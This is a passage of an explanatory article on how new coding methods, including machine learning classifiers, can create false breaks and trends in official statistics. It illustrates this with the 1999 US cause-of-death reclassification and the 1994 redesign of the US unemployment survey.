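# Detecting false trends when AI enters official statistics

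## How a change of method can look like a change in the world

Official statistics are the figures that governments publish about their own countries, such as how many people have a job, what people die of, and which industries are growing. National statistical offices produce most of them from surveys, censuses and administrative records such as death certificates and tax returns. Much of this raw material is text, which has to be sorted into categories before it can be counted. Before an office can publish the number of gardeners in a country, for example, a person or a program has to decide which answers count as "gardener". Statisticians call this step coding. For each answer, the coder picks one category from a fixed official list, called a classification, and the published figure is a count of these choices.

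Clerks used to do nearly all of this by hand. Programs with fixed rules took over part of the work, and models that learn to link words to codes from examples people have already coded are now taking over more. *Improving the output quality of official statistics based on machine learning algorithms* (Meertens, Diks and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2018 count of 136 machine learning projects at statistical offices in 25 countries; 78 of the projects used models to sort items into classes.

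Different coders make different mistakes. If a new coder classifies the same survey answers, the count of gardeners will come out a little different, even though the country has exactly as many gardeners as before. In a published series, that difference appears between last year's figure and this year's, where readers look for real changes. Rewording a question or revising a list of categories can cause the same problem, and statisticians worked out most of the tests for it long before machine learning became a concern.

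### From one answer to a published figure

A woman who works at a garden centre might be sampled for a labour force survey, the regular household survey used to produce employment figures. The *Generic Statistical Business Process Model Version 5.2* (2025), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), is the standard description of how offices make statistics. It splits the work into steps that can overlap or repeat, and her answer would pass through roughly the following ones.

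An interviewer or a web form records that a worker "looks after plants and helps customers". A model may already be used in this collection step, for instance to read handwriting on a paper form.

Next, the job has to be coded. A respondent whose answer mentions plants could be a gardener, a nursery worker or a shop assistant. A clerk can look up the code, a rule can match on the word "plants", or a machine learning model can pick the most likely code. Models already do this in production. *Streamlining business functions in official statistical production with Machine Learning* (2025) reports results for codIA, which assigns codes from Spain's list of industries, CNAE-2025, both as an automatic coder and as a coding assistant.

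The next step is editing and imputation, which means repairing wrong values and filling gaps. Suppose she typed 400 weekly hours instead of 40 and left her pay blank. A rule flags the hours, and the office fills in her pay with an estimate, often based on people who resemble her. A model can also supply that estimate. UNECE's *Machine Learning for Official Statistics* (2021) treats editing and imputation as one of three main uses of learned models, alongside text coding and image analysis.

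The office then gives her a weight. If she represents 500 people in the population, a wrong code for her counts as a wrong code for all 500. Offices set the weights to match known population totals and to make up for people who did not respond. They can use a model here too, to predict who those people are.

Finally the office adds up the weighted records, checks the totals and publishes them. The usual checks include comparisons with earlier rounds and with other sources. These catch absurd results, but they could miss a false 15% rise in gardeners after a mild spring because such a rise is plausible.

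### Break, drift and silent distortion

A break, or discontinuity, is a jump in a series caused by a change of method. *Estimation of discontinuities from the introduction of tablet based data collection* (Smith et al., 2024) examines a survey that moved to tablets and points out that the resulting shift in measured spending is not a real change in spending. Anyone who compares the years before and after has to adjust for it. *Using state space models as a statistical impact measurement of survey redesigns* (2019) explains that without an adjustment, users may be unable to tell a real movement from a difference in measurement bias.

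Drift is slower. The coder stays the same, but the incoming records gradually stop resembling the ones it was trained on, and its errors change as a result. New job titles appear, or an old title comes to mean something else. Offices are exposed to this because they often train a model once and then use it for a long time. Meertens and colleagues attribute this practice to the cost of labelling new data by hand in every period. *Leveraging Machine Learning for Official Statistics* (2024) reports that the performance of a Dutch model for identifying innovative companies from their website text declined fairly fast when researchers tested it on the same sites at later dates. Large language models stayed at 86 to 87% accuracy across the dates, but did less well on companies that were new to them.

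A statistical office with an ageing model can leave it alone and let drift build up, or retrain it and risk a break in the series. UNECE notes that a private company might switch techniques whenever the results are poor, but a statistical office can't, because the credibility of its figures depends on sound and transparent methods.

Either kind of error becomes a silent distortion when nobody announces it and users cannot see it in the figures. This can happen without bad faith, since the office itself may not know about the error. De Boom and Reusens (2023), in *Changing Data Sources in the Age of Machine Learning for Official Statistics*, warn that a field in somebody else's database may be the output of a model. When the supplier updates that model without telling anyone, the values shift slightly, and any model the office has built on them starts to make different errors.

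### The arithmetic of a measured share

Two numbers describe a coder's errors for a given category. Sensitivity is the share of true members that the coder finds. Specificity is the share of non-members that it correctly leaves out. Together they fix the share that an office will measure, on average:

> measured share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

The first term is the real gardeners the coder finds, and the second is the people it wrongly counts as gardeners. The formula is common in medicine, where the "coder" may be a blood test or a diagnosis in a patient's file. *Data Quality in Electronic Health Record Research* uses it for diagnosis codes. The arithmetic is the same whether a clerk, a fixed rule or a neural network does the coding.

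Suppose a country has 100,000 workers, of whom 5,000 are gardeners both this year and next. The old coder has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99%. It correctly identifies 4,000 of the gardeners and misses 1,000. It also wrongly counts 1% of the other 95,000 workers as gardeners, which adds 950 people. The office therefore publishes a share of 4.95%, very close to the true 5%.

Next year the office brings in a better coder. Specificity stays at 99% and sensitivity rises to 95%. The new coder finds 4,750 of the 5,000 gardeners and still wrongly counts the same 950 outsiders, so the published share is now 5.7%. Accuracy, the share of all records coded correctly, rises from 98.05% to 98.8%, which is an improvement by the ordinary test. However, the number of gardeners also appears to have jumped by 15%.

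The old coder's total was close to correct only by luck, because its 1,000 misses nearly cancelled its 950 false additions. The new coder kept all 950 false additions but had only 250 misses to offset them. Statisticians distinguish gross error, the number of wrongly coded records, from net error, which is what remains in the total after opposite errors cancel. Gross error fell from 1,950 with the old coder to 1,200 with the new one, but net error went from 50 gardeners too few to 700 too many. The new coder is therefore more accurate on individual records, but the published total is further from the true number.

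Something similar happened with a real model at Statistics Netherlands. Scholtus and van Delden (2020), in *On the accuracy of estimators based on a binary classifier*, describe a text-mining model that identifies cyber-related crimes in police reports. Two people read a random sample of 1,718 reports from 2016 and marked 168 as cyber-related. The basic model counted 166. Its developers then retrained it separately for different groups of crimes so that it would work equally well across them. The retraining achieved this, but the count for the same reports rose to 190. The third row of the table shows a hypothetical model that Scholtus and van Delden used to emphasize the point.

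| Model | Cyber-related reports missed | Other reports wrongly counted | Gross error | Net error | Count (people found 168) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 35 | 33 | 68 | −2 | 166 |
| Retrained | 29 | 51 | 80 | +22 | 190 |
| Made-up | 32 | 14 | 46 | −18 | 150 |

An office that used the basic model one year and the retrained one the next would have shown cybercrime rising by about 14% even if crime had not changed. The made-up model beats the basic one on sensitivity, specificity and the usual machine learning scores, but its total is much further off. With 68 errors in a sample of this size, chance alone could move the basic model's net error by about 16 reports either way, so its errors may balance less well than they appear to.

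### A jump, a false slope and a change that disappears

The gardeners example shows the simplest kind of error, a jump between two periods. Drift creates a false trend instead. If the old coder's sensitivity falls by two points a year while the true share of gardeners stays at 5%, the published share falls by 0.1 points a year. After five years it is 4.45%, a decline of 10%, and no single year stands out. A gradual hand-over also creates a false trend. If the office passes a few more records to the new coder each year, the 15% jump spreads out into what looks like steady growth.

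An error can also hide a real change. Suppose the office brings in its better coder in the same year that the true share of gardeners falls from 5% to 4.2%. The new coder measures 4.95%, the same as the old one measured the year before. The published line stays flat even though about one gardener in six has left the trade. This is probably the worst outcome, because a flat line gives nobody a reason to investigate.

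### Why good accuracy scores do not help

Accuracy reflects the sum of misses and false additions, but the error in a total is the difference between them, so a high accuracy score doesn't determine the size or even the direction of the net error. Averaging accuracy over a whole classification makes this worse, because common jobs dominate the average. A model that gets 90% of job titles right may be nearly perfect on teachers and nurses but very poor on some rare trade.

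Random errors tend to cancel out as the number of records grows, but errors that lean in one direction do not. *A Bayesian Approach for Accurate Classification-Based Aggregates* (Meertens, Diks and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a model that looks for webshops among 100,000 companies, of which 10,000 are webshops. The model misses 1% of the webshops and wrongly counts 0.5% of the other companies. The expected count is 10,350, which is 3.5% too high, and it would still be 3.5% too high with ten times as many companies. *Misclassification Bias in Statistical Learning* (Meertens, 2021) describes an election in which candidate A has 66 million voters and candidate B has 74 million. A classifier that uses voters' tweets correctly identifies 93% of A's voters and 87% of B's, so its totals show A winning by 71 million to 69 million.

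Small categories are distorted most, because their false additions come from everyone outside the category. If specificity drops from 99% to 98%, the count of gardeners rises by another 950 people, or 19% of the true number. For a trade with only 500 members among the 100,000 workers, the same drop adds 995 people, about twice the size of the trade. For a category that covers half the workforce, it adds 500 people to 50,000, which few people would notice. The added people mostly come from similar categories, so the error is worst for a small occupation that people describe in the same words as a big one.

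### Steady errors shrink real changes

An office has some reason to leave its coding model unchanged. If the model's errors are steady, much the same bias is present in both years, so most of it drops out of the difference between them. Scholtus and van Delden conclude that for things that change gradually, an estimated difference between two periods will usually be less biased than the two levels are. They say this advantage is lost when someone updates the model between the periods or the incoming data change substantially.

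Even a coder whose errors never change distorts the trend, though. Write the central formula for two years and subtract, and the constant part cancels, which leaves:

> measured change = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true change

For the old coder the factor is 0.79. If the true share of gardeners rises from 5% to 6%, the published share rises from 4.95% to 5.74%, which misses about a fifth of the increase. The new coder, with a factor of 0.94, would miss far less. The same effect occurs in regressions on yes-or-no outcomes. Meyer and Mittag, in *Misclassification in Binary Choice Models*, cite a 1998 result that measured effects fall short of the true ones in proportion to the sum of the two error rates, provided the errors are unrelated to the variables under study.

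A coder's misses and false additions cancel at only one true share, which Meertens and colleagues work out as the rate of false additions divided by the sum of the two error rates. For the old coder, that share is 4.76%. The old coder undercounts gardeners when their true share is higher than this and overcounts them when it is lower, so the whole series shrinks towards 4.76%.

Anyone who knows the two error rates can correct the measured share by solving the central formula for the true share, which gives (measured share + specificity − 1) divided by (sensitivity + specificity − 1). In *The apparent prevalence, the true prevalence*, Habibzadeh, Habibzadeh and Yadollahie (2022) apply this correction to a coronavirus antibody survey in Andorra, where 9.7% of about 70,000 people tested positive. The correction raises the share to 10.5%, but it also widens the uncertainty range from 9.5%–9.9%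 to 8.2%–12.9%, because the test's error rates came from a trial on only 96 people.

A statistical office often can't separate the formula's three unknowns using published figures alone, because each new figure supplies only one number. It can get the extra data it needs by coding the same records with the old and the new method (double coding), running both methods over the same period on separate samples (a parallel run), or having people code a random sample of the records that the model codes (an audit sample).

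## US deaths in 1999: coding the same certificates twice

Statisticians who compile death figures have long used double coding because the World Health Organization revises their classification, the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), every decade or two. The United States used the ninth revision, ICD-9, for deaths from 1979 to 1998 and ICD-10 for deaths from 1999 onwards. The number of categories rose from about 5,000 to about 8,000. A heart attack, for instance, went from one code to six, depending on which part of the heart it damaged.

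Extra detail does little harm to a published series, since offices add the fine codes up into broad causes. The trouble in 1999 came mostly from the rules for choosing between causes. In Part I of a US death certificate, the doctor writes the chain of conditions that led to the death, with the most immediate at the top and the one that started the chain at the bottom. Part II is for other conditions that contributed. The main published figures count each death once, under its "underlying cause", the disease or injury that set off the chain. Doctors often fill in the form badly, so the ICD includes rules for picking the underlying cause from whatever they wrote.

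One of these, Rule 3, applies when the condition picked so far is a direct consequence of another condition on the certificate. The other condition then replaces it. The detailed instructions for the rule changed, and under ICD-10 they accept pneumonia as a consequence of far more conditions than under ICD-9. The rule itself reads almost the same in both revisions, and the ICD-10 wording sounds stricter if anything ("obviously a direct consequence", where ICD-9 had "can be considered a direct sequel").

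Suppose an old man breaks his hip in a fall and dies of pneumonia six weeks later. His doctor writes pneumonia in Part I of the death certificate and the fall in Part II. Under ICD-9, the fall could replace pneumonia as the underlying cause only if it happened less than four weeks before the death, so his death would count as pneumonia. ICD-10 removed that limit, so his death would count as an accident. Larger numbers of deaths moved from pneumonia to stroke or cancer in the same way.

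Published deaths from influenza and pneumonia fell 30.7%, from 91,871 in 1998 to 63,686 in 1999. Nearly all of the drop came from a 1999 change in the rules of ACME, a program that had picked the underlying cause for most US deaths since 1968. ACME used fixed rules, and no learned model was involved.

### The 1996 certificates

The National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS), which compiles US death figures, had prepared for the 1999 change with a bridge-coding study, in which the same death certificates are coded under both the old and new revisions of the classification. *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10* (Anderson, Miniño and colleagues, 2001) reported the first results. The US has run such studies since at least the fifth revision, and *Implementation of ICD 11 for Mortality Reporting in the US* (Anderson, 2023) lists another among the tasks for the move to ICD-11.

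NCHS took deaths from 1996, which already had ICD-9 codes, and ran the same certificate data through the ICD-10 versions of the coding programs. One program coded each condition on the certificate, and ACME then selected the underlying cause. NCHS matched the results to the original records, so each death had an underlying cause under both revisions. The matched file covered 1,852,671 of the year's 2,314,690 deaths.

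For each cause, Anderson and colleagues then divided the number of deaths under ICD-10 by the number under ICD-9 to get the comparability ratio. A ratio of 1.00 means that the new revision leaves the total unchanged, and a ratio of 1.20 means that it adds 20%. The comparison only works if both counts cover the same category. For example, ICD-9 tables grouped accidents with the harmful effects of medical treatment, but ICD-10 tables separate them, so a ratio of the two published totals would partly measure the change in grouping. To avoid this, the researchers worked out which ICD-9 codes matched each new heading.

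| Cause | Deaths under ICD-9 | Deaths under ICD-10 | Comparability ratio | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Septicemia (blood poisoning) | 17,791 | 21,258 | 1.1949 | 0.0042 |
| Influenza and pneumonia | 72,371 | 50,526 | 0.6982 | 0.0018 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 19,121 | 29,707 | 1.5536 | 0.0071 |
| Nephritis and related kidney disease | 20,242 | 24,939 | 1.2320 | 0.0044 |

Under ICD-10, septicemia gained many deaths from pneumonia through Rule 3, and others because septic shock moved into the category. Kidney disease gained deaths because ICD-9 had put end-stage renal disease under a vague heading outside that category. Alzheimer's gained deaths because ICD-9 had required a definite diagnosis. If a doctor wrote "Alzheimer's-type dementia", the death was coded as presenile dementia, and about 95% of the added deaths came from that category.

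The change to ICD-10 reordered the leading causes of death. With the 1996 deaths coded under ICD-9, Alzheimer's was not in the top ten. Under ICD-10 it was eighth, and influenza and pneumonia fell from sixth to seventh, behind diabetes. Even a ratio close to one can shift thousands of deaths. Heart disease had a ratio of 0.9858, which meant 8,841 fewer deaths were assigned to it.

### One adjustment, worked through

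To compare 1998 with 1999, an analyst multiplies the 1998 count by the ratio to estimate what it would have been under the new revision. For influenza and pneumonia, 91,871 × 0.6982 is 64,144. The 1999 count of 63,686 is 30.7% below the original 1998 count but 0.7% below the adjusted one.

A state can do the same with its own deaths. Wisconsin Department of Health Services' *ICD-10/ICD-9 Comparability Ratios for 113 Selected Causes of Death* gives an example in which the state had 317 septicemia deaths in 1998 and 376 in 1999, an apparent rise of nearly 19%. Multiplying the 1998 count by the comparability ratio of 1.1949 (printed on the page as 1.19) gives 379 deaths on the same basis as the 1999 count, so the rise disappears.

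Wisconsin also gives a margin of error. It multiplies the ratio, its standard error, 1.96 and the adjusted count, which comes to 3.7 deaths either way, or a range of 375.3 to 382.7. The 1999 count of 376 falls inside, and the state concludes that nothing much changed. The conclusion is right but the margin is far too narrow, because it allows only for uncertainty in the ratio. Deaths also vary by chance from year to year, and for a count of 317 the standard error from this source alone is about 18 deaths, or 5.6%. The formula in Anderson and colleagues' report combines both sources:

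> relative error of adjusted count ≈ √(relative error of count² + relative error of ratio²)

Standard errors of 5.6% for the count and 0.35% for the ratio give a margin of about 42 deaths either way, and the 1999 count has its own margin. If Wisconsin had recorded 390 septicemia deaths in 1999, its method would have indicated a real rise, even though a difference of 11 deaths could easily be due to chance.

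### A ratio measured on 1996 deaths

The adjustment works much less well for Alzheimer's. Wisconsin had 513 Alzheimer's deaths in 1998, and multiplying by the ratio gives 797. The 1999 count was 1,169, still 47% higher.

Part of the reason is that the ratio was out of date. It depends on how many deaths were coded to presenile dementia and would move to Alzheimer's, and that number was growing fast. Nationally it rose from 11,877 in 1996 to 15,672 in 1998, while deaths coded to Alzheimer's itself rose only from 21,397 to 22,725. Combining the two categories for 1998 gives a ratio of about 1.69, and Anderson and colleagues thought the true figure for 1999 could be as high as 1.8 or 1.9. Even 1.9 would bring Wisconsin's adjusted count only to 975. The rest of the gap could be a real increase, or Wisconsin's doctors may have favoured the looser wording more than doctors elsewhere. The two published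 totals aren't enough to separate these explanations, though double coding Wisconsin's own 1998 certificates would have largely done so.

A comparability ratio therefore depends on what people write on certificates as well as on the two revisions. This also affected kidney disease, on a smaller scale. Doctors reported end-stage renal disease on about 1,900 more death certificates in 1999 than in 1996, which would raise the ratio from 1.23 to roughly 1.3.

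For the same reason, a ratio for the whole population may be wrong for part of it. The rules are the same for nearly everyone, but groups differ in what they die of and in what else is on the certificate. *Comparability ratio*, a reference page from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, warns against applying the published ratios to separate age, race or sex groups. Infant figures in the 2001 report hint at how far off they could be. The ratio for septicemia was 1.38 among infants and 1.19 for all ages, and the ratio for influenza and pneumonia was 0.76 among infants and 0.70 for all ages. The infant ratios are based on only 121 and 303 deaths, but the differences are larger than chance would usually produce.

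### The traffic behind a ratio

The comparability ratio measures only net change, so large flows in opposite directions can hide behind a ratio of 1.00.

In *The impact on relative risk estimates of inconsistencies between ICD-9 and ICD-10*, Richardson (2006) measured the gross flows on a later and fuller version of the file, with 2,296,922 double-coded deaths. Richardson treated the ICD-10 code as correct and measured how well the ICD-9 code matched it. Sensitivity is therefore the share of deaths in an ICD-10 category that ICD-9 coding put in the same category. It ranged from 0.26 to 1.00 across about 130 causes. The ratios in the last column are calculated from the counts.

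| Cause | Same category under both | ICD-9 only (left) | ICD-10 only (entered) | Sensitivity | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer | 147,147 | 4,426 | 2,059 | 0.986 | 0.98 |
| Alcoholic liver disease | 10,420 | 1,542 | 1,551 | 0.870 | 1.00 |
| Pneumonia | 55,687 | 26,615 | 1,485 | 0.974 | 0.69 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 20,597 | 695 | 13,070 | 0.612 | 1.58 |
| Other land transport accidents | 678 | 51 | 1,932 | 0.260 | 3.58 |

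Under the new revision, about one death in eight left the alcoholic liver disease category and, by coincidence, almost exactly as many entered it, so the comparability ratio was 1.00. If doctors began to write one of the affected phrases more often, more deaths would move in one direction, and the published series would shift despite that ratio.

Pneumonia has one of the better sensitivities, but its total fell by 30%. The fall comes entirely from its specificity of 0.988. Of the 2.2 million people who died of something else by the ICD-10 rules, 1.2% were coded as pneumonia deaths under ICD-9. That is 26,615 deaths, nearly half as many as in the whole ICD-10 category. The lowest sensitivity, 0.26, belongs to a category that held only 729 deaths under ICD-9. Under ICD-10, coders have less freedom to assume that an unspecified vehicle was a motor vehicle, so a few thousand deaths moved out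 of the motor vehicle category, which had held some 43,000, and many of them moved into this small one.

Net figures are enough for comparing totals, but not for research that follows individual people. Richardson's example is a study of workers in which those with a hazardous exposure mostly died before 1999 and the others mostly died later. In the extreme case, where every exposed worker has an ICD-9 code and every unexposed worker has an ICD-10 code, a true doubling of the risk of death from renal failure would appear as an increase of only 44%. If the exposed workers had the ICD-10 codes instead, it would appear as a near-tripling. For lung cancer, the error never exceeds about 2%.

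### The missing fifth

The ratios in the 2001 report were preliminary because a fifth of the deaths were missing from the file, and not at random. The programs had rejected more than 450,000 certificates, some because they mentioned causes that need careful handling, such as deaths in surgery, and some because the software didn't recognise the wording. People had to code these by hand, and only 13,703 were ready in time. NCHS also left out about 40,000 certificates whose stated cause had been provisional or had later turned out to be wrong. Anderson and colleagues dropped the causes most affected. For the rest, they assumed that the missing deaths would move between categories much as the included ones did, and calculated the standard errors as if they had a simple random sample.

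The final file allows a check on that assumption. Miniño and Anderson report in *Documentation for the Public Use Multiple Cause of Death File on Comparability* that only 0.9% of its 2,318,212 records lack an ICD-10 code. CDC's final ratio for influenza and pneumonia is 0.6974, almost the same as the preliminary ratio. For Alzheimer's it is 1.5812, above the preliminary 95% range of 1.5398 to 1.5675, and for kidney disease it is 1.2555, above a range that ended at 1.2407. The preliminary standard errors were tiny because the file was huge, but they measured only chance variation. If the earlier records kept their codes, the Alzheimer's deaths added between the two files have a ratio of about 1.8, so the difficult certificates apparently had different ratios from the easy ones.

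Software errors also affected some ratios. ICD-10 coding attributed almost 9% fewer deaths to bacterial sepsis in newborns, mostly because of errors in the new programs, which NCHS planned to fix with the 2001 data. The faulty ratio is still the right one for comparing 1998 with 1999, provided the same faulty programs coded the 1999 deaths. Fixing the programs then causes a second break in the opposite direction, which needs its own ratio.

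### When only the coder changes

Offices also change their coding software without changing the classification. Ireland did so for deaths from 2018, as CSO's *Implementation of IRIS software for the automated coding of deaths in Ireland* describes. In the United States, NCHS replaced its old programs in 2022 with MedCoder, which uses machine learning. According to CDC's *A Timelier Understanding of Death*, MedCoder codes nearly 90% of records automatically, compared with less than 75% before. For a similar change in England and Wales, the Office for National Statistics' *Impact of the Implementation of IRIS Software for ICD-10 Cause of Death* (2014) reports that 95% of 38,718 deaths coded twice stayed in the same chapter, the broadest level of the ICD. Still, seven chapters gained deaths and five lost them by more than chance would explain. The new software also applied a newer version of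 the ICD-10 rules, so the figures combine the effects of both changes.

The 1996 design can be reused by running the old and new coders on the same certificates and publishing the ratios with the gross flows behind them. In 1996, a death could have two correct codes because ICD-9 and ICD-10 define their categories differently. But when the classification stays the same and two coders disagree, at least one has normally made a mistake, and the ratio doesn't show which. Experienced people would therefore also need to code a sample without seeing either program's answer. They should spend most of their time on certificates where the programs disagree, and some on those where they agree, since both can make the same mistake. This would give the sensitivity and specificity of each coder and show whether the old figures or the new ones need correcting.

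The choice of certificates also matters more. When an office goes from coding 75% of records automatically to coding 90%, a program takes over 15% of all records from people, and a break could easily start with those records. Certificates of this kind were missing from the 2001 results. The study has to compare the whole old process, including the clerks, with the whole new one. With a learned model, it should also leave out every certificate the model saw in training, because the model may reproduce the old codes on those and make the break look smaller than it will be.

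A small sample can also hide a false trend in a rarer cause of death. When the ratio of the new count to the old is close to one, its standard error is roughly the square root of the number of deaths that moved into or out of the cause, divided by the old count. In a sample the size of the British one, a cause responsible for one death in a thousand would have about 39 deaths. If deaths moved at the same rates as for alcoholic liver disease, about five would leave and five would enter, giving a standard error of 8%. A false rise of 15% could then pass for chance. Two programs can code a whole year's certificates for little more than the cost of computer time, so the office needs to sample only for the part of the coding that people do.

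The study has to be repeated whenever the coder changes, and software changes far more often than the ICD. ONS switched to a newer program, MUSE 5.5, in January 2020 and to MUSE 5.8 two years later. *Cause of death coding in mortality statistics, software changes* (2022) gives the differences both for the change from MUSE 5.5 to 5.8 and for the full change from the last version of IRIS, so anyone with a longer series doesn't have to multiply one ratio by another.

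## US unemployment in 1994: running the old and new surveys side by side

A statistical office can code the same death certificate twice because its text doesn't change, but it can't easily interview the same person twice. Someone who has just told one interviewer that she did no work last week will tend to repeat that answer to the next, and by the following month she may have found a job. So when an office changes its questions, or how it asks them, it usually does a parallel run, giving each version to a separate group of people. Unlike in double coding, the two groups and their interviewers may differ for reasons unrelated to the change. In 1994 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) learned that most of a difference it had measured this way came from the parallel run itself, not from its new questionnaire.

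### Mode effects

The mode of a survey is the channel through which people answer it, such as a visit, a phone call, a paper form or a web page. A mode effect is a difference in the answers caused by the channel alone. People who hear a list of options over the phone tend to remember the last ones, while people who read the list on a screen lean towards the first. Many people will admit to debts or heavy drinking on a form but not to a stranger. A good interviewer notices when a question puzzles someone and explains it, which a web page can't do. A language model that asks follow-up questions would be another mode.

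The survey mode also affects who answers. Some people never answer phone calls but will fill in a form on their phone, and others do the reverse. When an office changes the mode, its figures combine this effect with changes in how people answer. Weighting can partly correct for a change in who answers, but not for people giving different answers because of the mode.

Most people filled in the 2021 census of England and Wales online without help, while the UK's Labour Force Survey relies on interviewers. ONS reports that the census put 71.9% of people aged 16 to 64 in work and the survey 74.9%, a gap of a million people. The main reason was probably furlough, the pandemic scheme that paid people to stay at home. Furloughed workers counted as employed, but some seem to have told the census they were out of work, despite guidance on how to answer. The two sets of questions also differed, so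 the gap wasn't purely a mode effect.

### A new questionnaire on a laptop

The US unemployment rate comes from the Current Population Survey (CPS), which the Census Bureau conducts for BLS by interviewing about 60,000 households a month. Each household takes part for four months, drops out for eight and returns for another four. By the early 1990s the questionnaire had hardly changed since 1967. Polivka and Miller (1998), in *The CPS after the Redesign*, describe how interviewers chose their opening question by looking at the respondent. They asked someone who appeared to be a homemaker, "What were you doing most of last week—keeping house or something else?" Most other adults heard "working" in place of "keeping house". A woman with a few hours of paid work could easily have left it out of her answer.

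Cohany, Polivka and Rothgeb, in *Revisions in the Current Population Survey Effective January 1994*, list other problems with the old questionnaire. Fewer than 20% of respondents took "last week" to mean Sunday to Saturday, as intended, so the new questionnaire gave the dates. The survey used "layoff" for a temporary break from work, but the word had come to mean losing a job for good, so interviewers now asked whether people expected to be called back.

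Interviewers also switched from paper to laptops. The laptop selected each question based on earlier answers and could carry answers forward from the previous month. The new questionnaire was too complicated to run on paper, and BLS had no money to put the old one on laptops. Without testing those two combinations, Cohany and colleagues could not separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the computer, so everything below describes their combined effect.

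### A forecast half a point too high

From July 1992 to December 1993, interviewers used the new method on a separate national sample of 12,000 households a month, while the main survey, the Current Population Survey (CPS), continued with the old one. During 1993 the unemployment rate averaged 0.5 percentage points higher in the test sample than in the CPS. The monthly gap ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 points, about as much variation as chance would produce. Polivka and Miller estimated the standard error of one month's rate from the full CPS at about 0.11 points. A sample a fifth of the size would have a standard error of roughly 0.24, giving the difference between the two rates a 95% margin of error of about half a point either way. Only the average over many months was precise enough to be useful, and based on it BLS expected the new method to raise the unemployment rate by 0.5 points.

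In January 1994 the main survey switched to the new method. BLS continued the test until May, now giving the test households the old paper questionnaire. If the new method added half a percentage point, the main survey's rate should have risen above the test sample's, but it stayed below. Households in the test sample had higher unemployment than those in the main survey whichever questionnaire they answered.

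Something else about the test was raising its figures, and Polivka and Miller called this the parallel survey effect. They couldn't identify its cause, but they suggested several possible ones. The test used a sample design borrowed from a national crime survey. It had its own supervisors and interviewers, and a quarter of the interviewers were new recruits at the start. In focus groups, supervisors reported that interviewers on the main survey had heavier caseloads, which left them less time to follow up with households that hadn't initially responded. People may also behave differently just because they know they are part of an experiment.

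### Separating the test from the method

The model treats each month's figure as a sum:

> measured rate = true rate that month + survey effect + method effect + chance

The baseline is the main survey under the old method, with both effects set to zero. Let *P* be the parallel survey effect and *N* the effect of the new method. The true rate cancels when one survey is subtracted from the other in the same month, which leaves two equations:

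> before January 1994: test rate − main rate = *P* + *N*
>
> from January 1994: test rate − main rate = *P* − *N*

*P* is half the sum of the two gaps, and *N* is half their difference. Before the swap, BLS had only the first equation and in effect assumed that *P* was zero.

Polivka and Miller fitted the model to the 20 months from October 1992 to May 1994. They allowed for the overlap between samples, since three-quarters of the households in each month's sample had also been in the previous one. They estimated *P* at 0.41 points and *N* at 0.079, which implies a gap of about 0.49 points before the swap and 0.33 after it. The standard error of *N* was 0.076, so the new method may have had no effect on the unemployment rate.

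The result depends on *N* being the same before and after January, and on the test staff using the old method just as the main survey had. The data can't confirm this, because two versions of the model with no parallel survey effect fit exactly as well. In one, the old method gave a rate 0.8 points higher when the test staff used it than it had in the main survey. In the other, the new method raised the measured rate by 0.5 points until December and lowered it by 0.3 points from January. Neither is easy to believe, especially as BLS had tried hard to keep each method the same throughout.

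People used to one questionnaire might also have answered the other differently. In January, 88% of the test households had already answered the new version, and by May only half had. If habit had mattered much, the gap between the surveys should have changed over those months, but it neither shrank nor reversed. The best support for the model came from outside the experiment, in 1994 work by Tiller and Welch that Polivka and Miller cite. Tiller and Welch used payroll data and unemployment insurance claims to estimate what the old method would have shown that year. They put the effect of the new method and new population weights at about 0.08 points.

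If BLS had stopped the test in December 1993, careful analysts would have added half a point to the 1993 unemployment rate before comparing it with 1994. That correction, meant to remove a false rise, would have overstated any fall by about 0.4 points, or roughly half a million people.

### What changed beneath a steady rate

The swap altered the other forecasts as well, though by less.

| Measure | 1993 average, old method | Expected change before the swap (points) | Final estimate (points) | Standard error | Multiplier |
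|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 6.8% | +0.5 | +0.08 | 0.08 | 1.009 |
| Share of women in work | 54.1% | +0.7 | +0.84 | 0.13 | 1.0156 |
| Share of men in work | 69.9% | −0.6 | −0.25 | 0.14 | 0.9964 |

The old and new surveys swapped roles in January 1994, when the new one became the official source, and the new one did count more women as employed. Multiplying women's 1993 employment rate of 54.1% by the adjustment factor of 1.0156 gives 54.9%, or about 750,000 more women in work. Polivka and Miller attribute the difference to the new wording, which dropped "keeping house" and asked directly about any work for pay and about family businesses. BLS did not revise its official series, so anyone who plots it without the adjustment will see these women appear to start work in January 1994.

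Polivka and Miller recommend the multiplier for long comparisons because it scales with the level of the series. If 40% of women were employed in an earlier year, the multiplier would add 0.62 points, while the flat adjustment would add 0.84. Both adjustments apply a figure measured in 1993 and 1994 to earlier decades. The old opening question may well have missed more jobs when interviewers assumed more women were homemakers, and the parallel run can't show whether it did. The US comparability ratio for Alzheimer's deaths went out of date in three years for a similar reason.

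Total unemployment showed no clear break, but its make-up changed a great deal. Similarly, some causes of death kept their totals in 1999 while many deaths moved in and out of them. The share of unemployed people who were returning to the job market rose by 31%, and the share looking for their first job fell by 38%. Part of this shift came from a small change in definition, because the old rules counted people who had only ever worked part time as looking for their first job.

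The share of unemployed people who had been out of work for 15 weeks or more rose by 17% under the new method. Under the old method, interviewers asked people every month how many weeks they had been looking. Only 26% of those unemployed in two consecutive months gave a second answer three to five weeks longer than the first. Laptops now added the four or five weeks automatically. The wording also mattered, because people could now answer in months or years. In January 1994 the laptops had no earlier answers to carry forward, yet the share out of work for 15 weeks or more was already 34.2% in the main survey, against 29.3% among the test households surveyed on paper.

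The unemployment rate of men aged 65 or over rose by 69%, from a base of 3.2%. The new questionnaire let older people say once that they were retired and then asked them directly whether they wanted a job. There were too few men in this age group to move the national rate in 1994. As Polivka and Miller point out, though, the redesign's effect on the overall rate could grow as the population ages, so a break that is close to zero in the first year may not stay there.

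### Without an overlap

Parallel runs are expensive. BLS had tested some of the changes in the 1980s but left them out of the CPS because it couldn't pay for a large enough overlap sample. An office that simply switches has only one series, and it must estimate the break from the shape of the line. The usual model is:

> *y*ₜ = *L*ₜ + *S*ₜ + *β* × *D*ₜ + *e*ₜ

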